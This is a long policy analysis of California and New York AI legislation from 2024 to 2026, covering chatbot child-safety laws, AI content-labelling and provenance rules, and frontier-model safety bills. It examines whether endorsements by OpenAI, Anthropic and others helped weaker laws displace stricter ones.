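On 13 October 2025, Governor Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064. He wrote that AB 1064 might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using chatbots, and that adolescents need to learn how to use AI safely. He promised to develop a further bill in 2026 and cited SB 243 as action he had already taken on the problem. The weaker law may therefore have made the veto easier, whether or not anyone intended this.

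Newsom's worry about a ban was reasonable. Later that month Character.AI, which faced several lawsuits, announced it would exclude users under 18. Common Sense Media considers companion chatbots unsafe for anyone under 18, so it had less reason to regret a ban.

### Rival ballot measures and a merger

After the veto, Common Sense Media tried to bypass the governor with a ballot measure, as Alastair Mactaggart had bypassed the legislature on privacy in 2018. The measure would have prohibited minors from using chatbots capable of erotic conversation, banned student smartphones in schools, and let families sue AI companies.

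In December 2025, OpenAI proposed a ballot measure of its own. CalMatters (2026) reports that it mirrored SB 243, with a suicide protocol and a reminder every three hours that the chatbot is AI. Each measure provided that if voters passed both, only the one with more votes would take effect. If 58% had voted for Common Sense Media's measure and 60% for OpenAI's, California would have ended up with roughly the rules it already had.

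This is better evidence of substitution than most endorsements. A company gains little from a measure that mostly repeats existing law, except a chance to defeat a stricter one. OpenAI may have sincerely thought that SB 243 struck the right balance, but SB 243 was already law and nobody was trying to repeal it. The measure could also have been a bargaining chip, but it would still have been a response to the stricter proposal.

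On 9 January 2026 the two sponsors announced a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media gave up the school phone ban and the prohibition on chatbots capable of erotic conversation. It also gave up families' right to sue, according to a news report republished by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange.

OpenAI gave up its own measure and accepted one that went much further than existing law. It would have required companies to estimate users' ages, assess risks to children every year, provide parental controls and submit to independent audits. It would also have banned advertising targeted at children and simulated romantic relationships with them, and the attorney general would have enforced it. OpenAI planned to contribute at least $10 million to the campaign, according to two unnamed people cited in the same report.

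Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told KQED that Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that trust mattered for the company's "societal license to be able to operate". Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, said its polling showed overwhelming support for stronger protections. If the polls were right, OpenAI risked losing in November and had good reason to settle. Steyer also had reason to settle, because he would no longer face a campaign funded by OpenAI.

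### Objections from other child-safety groups

Other advocates disliked the deal and the way the sponsors had reached it. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* describes a letter to legislators from the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California. The two groups argued that the measure would exempt AI companies from existing consumer protections. They also argued that its definition of the harms it covered, "severe harms", left out emotional distress that a chatbot might cause.

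John Bennett of CITED objected that Common Sense Media had negotiated alone with OpenAI. He said advocates usually introduce a very strong proposal and then bargain from it in the legislature. He also suspected that OpenAI wanted a law that would be hard to change, because amending the measure would take a two-thirds vote of the legislature. Padilla shared this concern and understood the measure to be a constitutional amendment, which would be even harder to change.

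In March a wider coalition that included EPIC asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure. EPIC (2026) said the measure limited families' ability to sue and let the companies responsible for harms write the rules. By then, at least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations.

Common Sense Media replied that the measure would be the strongest youth AI safety law in the country, whether voters or legislators passed it. Steyer had said in January that he would use any political tool available to get most of what he wanted. The reply is a fair answer to anyone comparing the measure with SB 243, but not to Bennett, who was concerned that the measure might prevent a stricter law later. The worked example implies that advocates should ask for more from a measure that will be hard to amend.

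The sponsors then halted their campaign and the matter returned to the legislature.

### SB 1119 in the legislature

Padilla's SB 1119 and a parallel Assembly bill responded to Newsom's promise of a new bill and built on the framework of the joint measure, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). Unlike the joint measure, both bills let families sue.

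Five trade groups asked for amendments in April. Their letter, the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), called the bill "an important step in the right direction" but opposed it in its current form. It urged legislators to wait and learn from SB 243, which it said would not take effect until July 2027. Only SB 243's reporting duty starts then, and TechNet acknowledged that the core requirements were already in force. Within six months of SB 243's signing, the groups were using this weaker law to argue against a stricter one.

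The trade groups had a stronger case about duplication. TechNet pointed out that companies would have to follow two different rules on reminders and two on responding to a crisis. Legislators solved most of this by deleting SB 243's rules for minors. The deletion appears to take effect in January 2027, but most of the new duties don't start until July, so for six months California may have fewer protections for children than it has now.

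Between April and July, the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego moved from opposing SB 1119 to offering support if legislators made it stricter. It wanted them to borrow from a New York bill that builds on AB 1064. In the same period, TechNet moved from opposition to "oppose unless amended". Common Sense Media supported the bill, and OpenAI was not on the July list of supporters and opponents.

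The bill passed on 31 August by 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly, and Newsom signed it on 10 September. Its official name is Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, has four main parts:

- **Age assurance.** A company must use the age signal that AB 1043 requires from devices and app stores, or else give every user the protections meant for children.
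- **Risk assessments.** Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, a company must assess the risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them.
- **Parental controls.** By default, a child can chat for an hour at a time and two hours a day. Notifications are off, and the chatbot does not draw on earlier conversations, with some exceptions for those aged 16 and over. Only a parent can change these settings.
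- **Independent audits.** An outside auditor must check compliance by 2029 and every two years after that. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.

OpenAI formally endorsed SB 1119 on 9 September, after the legislature passed it and a day before Newsom signed it. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote that the company had "recently signaled" its support and that the bill built on the joint measure. He also announced support for three other California bills. He wrote that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the four bills and had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. He did not say whether SB 1119 was among those it had declined to endorse.

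The endorsement may have reassured Newsom, but it came too late to show much about what OpenAI wanted while legislators were still writing the bill. The company's product changes are better evidence of that. After the Raine family sued, OpenAI announced that parents could link to their teenagers' accounts, turn off features such as memory and receive alerts about acute distress. OpenAI had already built much of what SB 1119 requires, so it had less to lose from the law, as Meta did with KOSA.

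### Whether OpenAI's involvement weakened the law

The table compares the main proposals. It uses SB 243 to stand for OpenAI's first measure, which largely copied it.

| Provision | AB 1064 (vetoed) | SB 243 | Joint measure (halted) | SB 1119 (enacted) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful responses | Chatbot must not be foreseeably capable of them | Suicide protocol; reasonable measures against sexual content for known minors | Safeguards against self-harm, violence, sexual content and emotional dependence | Reasonable measures against 14 kinds of response |
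| Time limits | None | Reminder every three hours | Parents can set limits | One hour per session and two per day, unless a parent changes them |
| Independent audits | None | None | Yes | Every two years |
| Private lawsuits | Children who suffer actual harm | Anyone injured, for at least $1,000 per violation | No new right to sue | Children who suffer actual harm |

SB 1119 covers far more than AB 1064 did, but it is more lenient about the most dangerous responses. Under SB 1119, a company that has taken reasonable measures can offer children a chatbot that might still encourage self-harm, which AB 1064 would have prohibited. Newsom had already rejected the stricter standard, so legislators had little chance of enacting it while he was governor.

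Companies also won changes during the summer. Earlier versions of SB 1119 required annual audits, allowed punitive damages and gave researchers access to audit data, but the final law does none of these. Families who sue over emotional harm must show serious distress. But legislators strengthened other parts, replacing a disputed ban on "excessively sycophantic" responses with specific rules against excessive flattery, simulated romance and encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support.

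The law is much stricter than OpenAI's first measure, so if the company was trying to keep California's rules no stricter than SB 243, it failed. OpenAI's later compromise probably helped the case for audits, which legislators had dropped from SB 243 at the industry's urging. It became harder to call audits unworkable once OpenAI had agreed to them.

The merger also ended Common Sense Media's original measure, the only proposal in California that could have kept children off the riskiest chatbots without Newsom's signature. Nobody knows whether that measure would have reached the ballot or survived a campaign against it.

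The joint measure would not have given families a new right to sue, but SB 1119 did, after other advocates objected. Bennett feared that if voters passed the joint measure, legislators could not easily fix such omissions. SB 1119 passed both chambers with well over two thirds of the vote, so a two-thirds requirement alone might not have stopped legislators from fixing them. Legislators might still have hesitated to reopen a law that voters had just approved, especially one written by a leading children's group.

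## Labels for AI-made content: California's AB 3211 and SB 942

California legislators considered two bills on labelling AI-made content in 2024. AB 3211 placed duties on AI developers, online platforms and camera makers, while SB 942 placed them only on AI developers. OpenAI, Microsoft and Adobe endorsed AB 3211 that August, after legislators weakened it. OpenAI was also opposing SB 1047, a stricter bill on frontier AI safety, so endorsing AB 3211 could have been a way to look cooperative. AB 3211 failed and SB 942 became law.

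### How labels and provenance data work

A visible label is a logo or line of text on an image or video. People can read it without special software, but anyone can crop it out or add one to a real photograph.

Provenance data is information attached to a file about how it was made. It is often stored as metadata in the file, such as the time and place of a photograph. Because ordinary metadata is easy to edit, an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), developed a standard for signing it. Under this standard, a camera or program attaches a record of what made the file and whether it used generative AI, and editing software can add later changes. The program signs the record cryptographically, together with a code computed from the content, so if someone alters the picture or the record, the two no longer match. The signature identifies who signed the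 record but doesn't prove that the record is true.

An invisible watermark is a pattern in the content itself, such as slight differences in the brightness of certain pixels or, in text, a pattern in the choice of words. Short texts have little room for one. *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024), a staff analysis of AB 3211 for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, illustrates this with a watermark that consists of using the word "banana" ten times. Nobody would notice it in a document of tens of thousands of words, but it would make up a tenth of a 100-word note.

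Metadata and watermarks are both easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without the original's metadata, and platforms often remove metadata when users upload a picture. Watermarks are harder to lose because they are part of the picture, but the committee's staff warned that screenshots, compression and editing programs can remove them too. A public tool for detecting a watermark can even help someone remove it, because they can keep altering the picture slightly until the tool no longer detects the watermark. Someone can also falsely mark a real photograph as AI-made by feeding it into an AI system that adds a watermark and changes nothing else.

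Even if a mark survives, people may not see it, because someone scrolling through a feed is unlikely to save a suspicious video and upload it to a checking tool. They depend on the platform to look for the mark and show it. The staff therefore described a plan in which AI developers mark what their systems make, camera makers let users mark real recordings, and platforms display the marks. AB 3211 included the whole plan, while SB 942 included only the part for AI developers.

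### AB 3211 and its amendments

Assemblymember Buffy Wicks introduced AB 3211 in February 2024. CITED, the group that later objected to OpenAI's ballot measure on chatbots, sponsored it. The April version required developers to put "maximally indelible" watermarks in everything their systems generated, including text, and to report any vulnerability or failure in a system to the state within 24 hours. It also required platforms to label content, look for AI content that carried no watermark, and make users disclose it. The maximum penalty was $1 million or 5% of a company's global revenue, whichever was greater. Committee staff calculated that a single violation could have cost Meta $6.7 billion.

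BSA, a software trade group whose members include Microsoft and Adobe, objected in April. According to TechRepublic, it criticized the range of content that developers would have to watermark and the requirement to provide checking tools, and called the system for reporting failures "unworkable". The last objection seems reasonable, because the 24-hour reporting deadline applied to any vulnerability in an AI system, not just problems with its watermarks.

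TechNet objected in *Floor Alert AB 3211 (Wicks)* (2024) that no program could watermark text. This was an exaggeration, because researchers had published methods, though none was dependable. TechNet also argued that a platform could not reliably detect content made with another company's AI. It preferred to start with consumer disclosures while watermarking matured, and wanted a federal standard instead of separate state standards.

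Legislators weakened the bill in stages. The June version, the California Legislature's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024), gave developers 96 hours instead of 24 to report failures in watermarks or provenance data, and required them to report only material failures. Later that month, legislators replaced the revenue-based penalty with a maximum of $500,000. They made the largest changes on 22 August, removing the 96-hour deadline, the watermarking of text, the independent audits of companies' risk reports, and the platforms' duty to search for unmarked AI content. Developers would instead test their marking methods and send the state the results within 90 days. On 23 August, legislators cut the maximum penalty again, to $100,000.

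The final text, the California Legislature's *California Digital Content Provenance Standards* (2024), still required platforms with at least two million monthly users in California to label any provenance data they detected in AI-made content, and to mark content without such data as having unknown provenance. Since most content carries no such data, the "unknown" label would have appeared on most posts. It also required platforms to report every year on how they moderated deceptive AI content, and new cameras and phones to let users attach provenance data to their recordings.

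The official list of supporters dated 15 August, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 3211* (2024), did not include OpenAI, Adobe or Microsoft. OpenAI and Adobe had joined the list by 25 August, two days after the final amendments, and Microsoft sent a letter of support. Adobe told TechRepublic that it had provided technical expertise for the bill. TechNet, NetChoice, CCIA and the California Chamber of Commerce still opposed the bill, as did Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group that had offered in April to support it if legislators amended it.

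On 31 August, the last day of the session, Senator Lena Gonzalez had the bill moved to the inactive file, and it died without a vote of the full Senate. The official history lists no reason. The trade groups' opposition may have contributed, and so may the Senate Appropriations Committee's warning that enforcement could cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year.

### The narrower law that passed

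Governor Newsom signed Senator Josh Becker's SB 942 in September 2024, according to the National Law Review. It originally covered developers of generative AI systems that were publicly available in California and had more than a million monthly users. The law required these developers to offer a free detection tool and put hidden provenance data in images, video and audio. The data had to identify the company, the system and the time of creation, and be extremely difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible. Developers also had to give users the option of a visible label.

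| Provision | AB 3211, April 2024 | AB 3211, final version | SB 942 as passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI developers covered | All | Those whose systems can make realistic fakes | Those with over 1 million monthly users |
| Content | Text, images, video and audio | Images, video and audio | Images, video and audio |
| Reports to the state | Failures within 24 hours | Test results within 90 days | None |
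| Platforms | Label content and search for unmarked AI content | Label provenance data they detect and mark other content "unknown" | No duties |
| Cameras and phones | Must offer watermarks | Must offer provenance data | No duties |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million or 5% of global revenue | $100,000 per violation | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately |

Under SB 942, a violation that lasted a year would cost a company about $1.8 million. AB 3211's final penalties were larger, and the text did not define what counted as one violation. If each unlabelled video counted as one, a platform could have owed far more.

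### Whether the endorsements were substitution

AB 3211 was not a substitute for SB 1047, because the bills covered different subjects. Labeling AI-made images does not stop a dangerous model from causing a disaster, and Newsom could have signed both bills. Endorsing AB 3211 might still have helped OpenAI oppose SB 1047 by showing that the company did not reject all regulation. A governor who has signed several AI bills may also find it easier to veto another. But if such indirect help made a bill a substitute, almost any bill a large company endorsed would count, because large companies nearly always oppose some other bill.

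Comparing the early version of AB 3211 with the final one makes a better case for substitution. The stricter text had a real chance of becoming law, since the Assembly passed the April version 62 to 0 and the bill had cleared three Senate committees by mid-August with most of its duties intact. If the companies offered their support in exchange for the August amendments, they helped replace a strict rule with a weaker one on the same matter.

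One of those amendments suited the endorsers particularly well, because the amended bill would have pushed their competitors towards a technology the endorsers had already adopted. Earlier versions required an invisible watermark, while the final one also accepted metadata if it was difficult to remove and followed widely adopted industry standards. The leading standard was C2PA's, which Microsoft and Adobe had helped develop. OpenAI had joined the coalition earlier in 2024, and its image generator DALL-E 3 already used the standard.

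The same facts also give the companies a reason to want the law even without the threat of a stricter one. Provenance data is of little use if platforms discard it, and Adobe can't make Instagram or X display it, but a law can. Many of the provisions legislators removed were also flawed. The committee's staff, who had no stake in the outcome, doubted that anyone knew how to watermark text and suggested a more proportionate penalty. BSA had made specific objections, and two of its members endorsed the bill once legislators had dealt with the main ones.

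AB 3211's duties on platforms also suggest that the companies' support for it was genuine, though the evidence is stronger for Microsoft than for OpenAI. Microsoft owns LinkedIn and the search engine Bing, which the bill would probably have covered. OpenAI had no large platform at the time, so these duties would have burdened it little, much as Meta's proposed age checks would mainly burden Apple and Google. OpenAI may have preferred AB 3211 to SB 942 because AB 3211 would have made other companies share the work of labelling. Still, a company that only wanted to block AB 3211 could have told legislators that SB 942 was enough.

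Three kinds of evidence would help settle the question. The companies' letters and meetings with Wicks's office before 22 August would show what they asked for and whether they threatened to fight the earlier version of the bill. Their lobbying in the last week of August would show whether they pressed senators to hold a vote, as companies that wanted the law would have done. OpenAI's messages to legislators and the governor about SB 1047 would show whether it cited AB 3211 as a reason to reject the safety bill.

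Without such evidence, the charge of substitution is weak. Adobe and Microsoft had a commercial interest in the amended bill whether or not a stricter alternative existed. OpenAI's motive is less clear, because it gained politically from the endorsement and would have borne less of the cost. AB 3211 also failed, so whatever the companies intended, their endorsement did not replace a stricter law with a weaker one.

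### Platforms and cameras return in 2025

Wicks and CITED tried again with AB 853, which extended SB 942 to platforms, recording devices and websites that host AI models. The Assembly passed it 58 to 2 in June 2025. Senate amendments in September removed several duties on platforms and device makers, according to the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025). Newsom signed the bill in October, and Consumer Reports welcomed it as a protection against scams and misinformation in *California Governor signs key artificial intelligence transparency bill into law*.

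AB 853 also delayed SB 942's start from January to August 2026. This gave companies more time and matched the date of a similar European rule, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026). From January 2027, large platforms must let users see whether content has provenance data and which AI system or device made it. Platforms only have to read data that follows widely adopted standards, so they could still miss a mark in an unusual format. The rules for recording devices begin in 2028.

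Passing the narrow law in 2024 therefore did not stop the legislature from adding most of the plan a year later. It may have helped, since Wicks could amend an existing statute instead of writing a new one. The companies' positions on AB 853 also help test their motives in 2024. AB 853 had much the same purpose as AB 3211, but companies no longer faced the threat of the strict April text. A company that had supported AB 3211 on its merits should therefore have supported AB 853 as well.

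Platforms can still remove provenance data from the files they give users. In 2026, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed amending a follow-up bill to bar platforms from removing this data from content that users download.

### The 2026 revision and TechNet's conditions

Becker revised the law again with SB 1000, which took effect on 30 September 2026. SB 1000 removed the threshold of a million users, so the law now also covers small developers and people who modify open models. It requires the hidden data to work with recognized industry standards and exempts minor edits such as cropping. It also ended the duty to offer a visible label. The Senate passed the bill 33 to 1 in May, according to CalMatters (2026). The Assembly passed an amended version 72 to 0 on 25 August, and the Senate approved the amendments two days later.

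CITED wanted to keep the visible label because it is the easiest way for consumers to find out where content came from. Becker argued that visible labels lead people to assume that everything unlabelled is real. ForensicVB, a company supporting the bill, wrote that offenders reportedly label real images of child abuse as AI-made so that investigators will give the images lower priority. Losing the visible label probably matters little for deepfakes, since anyone who wanted to deceive others would have declined it anyway.

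TechNet's position in June was "support if amended". In a letter partly reproduced in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), the group praised the bill for favouring hidden data over "unfeasible" visible labels. It also asked for an exemption for sales to businesses, looser limits on the data that developers could collect through their checking tools, and direct duties on companies that license an AI system. Legislators granted only the last request. Once a developer notifies a licensee that has removed the hidden data, the licensee must now fix the system or stop using it.

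A conditional endorsement like this is more informative than a simple one, because legislators can see which provisions a group wants to change. TechNet's preferences had also shifted. In 2024 it preferred consumer disclosures to watermarks, which it considered premature, and in 2026 it preferred hidden data to visible labels. Provenance technology had improved in between, so TechNet may have had good reason to change its mind. But in both years it praised one method of marking content while arguing against requiring another.

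### The European labelling duty

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form, and it covers text as well as images, video and audio. Businesses and public bodies that publish deepfakes generally have to disclose that the content is artificial. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, compared with $5,000 a day in California.

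*California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from Sen. Josh Becker's office, reports that the chairs of the European working group on marking said their rules align with California's and would apply from the same date, 2 August 2026. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed giving AI systems already on the market until February 2027 to start marking their output. Under that proposal, many of the most widely used systems would have had six more months in Europe than in California.

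The AI Act became law at the start of August 2024, a few weeks before OpenAI, Microsoft and Adobe endorsed AB 3211. The Act would require them to mark AI-made content for European users, so doing the same for Californians would have cost them little extra. This makes it more plausible that they were willing to accept the bill for its own sake, but it also makes their endorsement weak evidence of how they would respond to a rule that required something new.

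## Frontier AI in California and New York: SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

When OpenAI endorsed the labelling bill AB 3211 in August 2024, California's larger dispute over AI was about SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill to prevent AI from causing catastrophes. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but a year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener. In December 2025, New York's governor proposed replacing the RAISE Act, a stricter bill that her legislature had passed, with the text of SB 53.

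### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train, as well as large modifications of such models that cost more than $10 million. It aimed to prevent harms such as mass casualties from biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

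Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and publish a safety protocol explaining how it would test for dangerous capabilities. The shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled, not copies that other people had downloaded. Before release, the developer had to test the model and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or use such a model itself except for training and evaluation.

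From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the attorney general. Companies that rent out computing power would have had to identify any customer who bought enough of it to train a covered model.

The attorney general could have sought penalties of up to 10% of a model's training cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. These penalties would have applied only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, but the attorney general could also have sued for damages or asked a court to order a company to comply. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have compared its safety protocol with those of its competitors, which would have given companies a reason not to fall behind the most careful developer.

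### Opposition and Anthropic's requests

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Meta said the bill would make California unattractive for AI development. OpenAI said the federal government should regulate AI and that the bill created legal uncertainty, according to a Reuters story carried by ThePrint. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) also argued that the bill was premature and would duplicate federal work. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) warned Wiener that the bill would hinder investment.

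OpenAI had objected to state regulation, but by the end of 2025 it was welcoming frontier AI laws in two states. Congress had still passed no such law, which is a fair reason to reconsider, but the state laws had also become much milder.

Anthropic took the position "support if amended" in July 2024. In its letter, Anthropic asked legislators to replace "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement" with deterrence. Pre-harm enforcement lets the state penalize a company for inadequate testing even if nothing has gone wrong. Under deterrence, the company chooses its own precautions and pays if they prove inadequate. Deterrence makes sense when nobody knows yet which tests work, because regulators might otherwise require the wrong ones. But it works badly for the largest disasters, because a company that would be bankrupted by a $50 billion judgment has no additional financial reason to avoid causing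 $500 billion in damage.

Legislators granted part of this request. On 21 August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill was "substantially improved" and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain (Anthropic, 2024). He credited the bill with giving companies real incentives to take foreseeable risks seriously. He still objected to the audit provisions and to the powers of the state agency that would write rules for auditors, because these retained some enforcement before harm occurred.

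Anthropic asked for a weaker version of SB 1047 while the strict one had a chance of passing, as a company engaged in substitution would. But it then gave the bill qualified support, even though the text still contained annual audits and a ban on unsafe releases. If it had preferred no law, it could have stayed opposed, as Google, Meta and OpenAI did. But its support was lukewarm, and a governor looking for reasons to veto the bill could have found some in its letter.

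### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that covering only the most expensive models might give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not the model was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, and he didn't rule out a state law.

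Newsom's first objection, that the bill missed dangerous small models, was a reason to widen it, while his second, that it burdened harmless uses, was a reason to narrow it. SB 53, which he signed a year later, also applies only to models above a computing threshold and reserves most of its duties for companies with large revenues, so his first objection applies to it at least as strongly. He may have thought that poor coverage mattered less in a law that only required disclosure, or he may have disliked the duties in SB 1047 themselves.

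In his veto message, Newsom mentioned over a dozen AI bills he had signed in the previous 30 days to address what he called specific, known risks. This is some evidence that milder bills make it easier to veto a strict one, although none of these bills was a substitute for SB 1047, and neither was AB 3211.

### What SB 53 kept and dropped

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, to recommend a policy on frontier models. Their June 2025 report called for more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Wiener based SB 53 on the report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch".

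Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and has over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model, with a summary of its risk assessments. SB 53 kept SB 1047's requirements for a published safety plan, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. It dropped the shutdown capability, the audits, the ban on unsafe releases and the duties on companies that rent out computing power.

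Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, by default every three months. This could matter a good deal if a company's most capable model is unreleased.

The law makes some of a company's promises binding. If a developer's framework commits it to withhold a model that fails a certain test, and it releases the model anyway, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. Releasing the same model would not violate the law if the developer had never made that commitment. A developer can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The maximum penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all of these duties.

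Much of the weakening of SB 53 came late. The Senate passed an earlier version 37 to 0 in May 2025, and the Assembly amended the bill on 5 September. The San Francisco Public Press (2026) reports that late amendments cut fines, narrowed whistleblower protections, relaxed incident reporting and removed independent audits. The whistleblower rules now mostly protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, while SB 1047 would have protected employees generally and some contractors. Wiener did not respond to the Public Press's request for records of his contacts with industry, and legislative officials declined to release them, so outsiders can't tell which company asked for which change.

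MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that the expert group's report recommended independent risk assessment as well as transparency. The group's advice therefore doesn't explain why the audits were dropped.

The September version of SB 53 displaced a stricter version of the same bill. It didn't displace SB 1047, which Newsom had already vetoed and would probably have vetoed again. The law also stops California's cities and counties from adopting their own rules, including stricter ones, on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

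### The laboratories' positions on SB 53

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while it was still a bill. Its announcement said that it would prefer federal regulation, but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Congress acted. It praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates". Anthropic had asked for a similar approach in 2024.

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, no strict frontier AI bill was pending in California, which makes the endorsement look more like genuine support. But New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, and the governor had not yet decided whether to sign it. A company that wanted to weaken the RAISE Act had good reason to help California establish a milder model first. Nothing on record shows that this was Anthropic's motive.

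Anthropic also had little to lose. In the text of SB 53, the legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The Secure AI Project, a sponsor of the bill, argued that the requirements were "minimal" compared with what companies already did. Such a law might even help a company that already discloses a lot, because its competitors would have to do the same. The Public Press reports that Anthropic spent $200,000 lobbying on the bill, but not which changes it sought.

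The California Senate Rules Committee's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), which lists the bill's supporters and opponents as of 9 September, does not include Google, Meta or OpenAI on either side. Trade groups including TechNet, CCIA, the Business Software Alliance and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill for them, or at least for some of the groups' members. Another group, the Chamber of Progress, argued that the bill's safety protocols would burden startups, though the version it criticized applied to developers that spent over $100 million on computing, which few startups do.

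In 2026, OpenAI said that it had supported SB 53, but the public record from 2025 contains little evidence of this. According to the San Francisco Public Press, Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly. Dayen reports in *The American Prospect*, a left-leaning magazine, that OpenAI was one of the companies that helped weaken the bill. The Senate's list of supporters also omits OpenAI, but this is weaker evidence because the list omits Anthropic too.

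OpenAI may mean that it supports the law as enacted, as it has since at least December 2025. It may also have told Wiener or Newsom privately that it could accept the final text. Its correspondence with their offices would be the best test of the claim. On the available evidence, though, OpenAI supported SB 53 only after it became law.

### The RAISE Act passes in New York

Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Bores told Transformer (*An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*) that he gave the leading AI companies an early draft in 2024 and a second draft that December. Some responded with detailed comments. He said those that did not included California venture capital groups that later spent heavily to kill the bill.

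Sources disagree about whether the RAISE Act required independent audits when it passed. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a client note from the law firm Cooley, says that the "original" act included an annual audit, which the 2026 amendments dropped. MultiState says that legislators removed the audit before the act passed.

The bill texts show that MultiState is right. The version introduced in March 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required an annual third-party audit and protected whistleblowers. The version that passed in June, published under the same title, did neither, so Governor Hochul did not remove the audit. Cooley seems to have compared the amendments with the March text, because its description of the companies covered also matches that version. Bores explained that New York's labour law already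 covered most of what the whistleblower section would have protected, but the texts don't show who wanted the audit removed.

The June version was still stricter than SB 53. It banned the release of any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its maximum fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same amounts SB 1047 would have allowed for a $100 million model. It covered developers based on what they spent on training, so a company with a powerful model was not exempt for having no revenue. With Chinese companies such as DeepSeek in mind, the sponsors also covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one.

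NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress asked Hochul to veto the RAISE Act. The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, signed lobbying contracts in the state worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertisements against RAISE and other New York bills. Polls found that 84% of New Yorkers supported RAISE, and 73 of the 79 letters legislators received were in favour.

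### The governor's replacement text

Hochul waited until December, then sent the sponsors a proposal that replaced the whole RAISE Act with SB 53's wording, almost unchanged. Lapowsky broke the story for Transformer in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an...*, relying on two unnamed people who had read the proposal. One of them complained that SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" and would now become a ceiling. They described the governor's message as "Take it or leave it."

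Copying SB 53 would have added little for New Yorkers. The law regulates what developers do, and it already required large developers to publish their frameworks, which anyone in New York could read. As Lapowsky points out, the main effect of a copy would be to let New York's attorney general enforce the same duties. By contrast, a state that copies Virginia's privacy law gives its residents rights they didn't have.

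Accounts of what the industry had asked for don't fully agree. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* reports that AI companies and startups, which it doesn't name, had urged that RAISE follow SB 53 more closely. A representative of Tech:NYC, the city's technology trade group, had told the New York Times that it wanted the same thing, and Dayen concludes that Hochul gave the group exactly what it sought. But Lapowsky's sources said that Hochul's proposal went further than what Tech:NYC had asked for, and that in negotiations the group had preferred some of RAISE's wording to SB 53's.

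Both accounts can be true, because a trade group can want a bill moved closer to California's law without wanting every clause that differs from it removed. Lapowsky's sources were clearly unhappy with Hochul, but they had no obvious reason to make Tech:NYC look more moderate than it was. Tech:NYC declined to comment.

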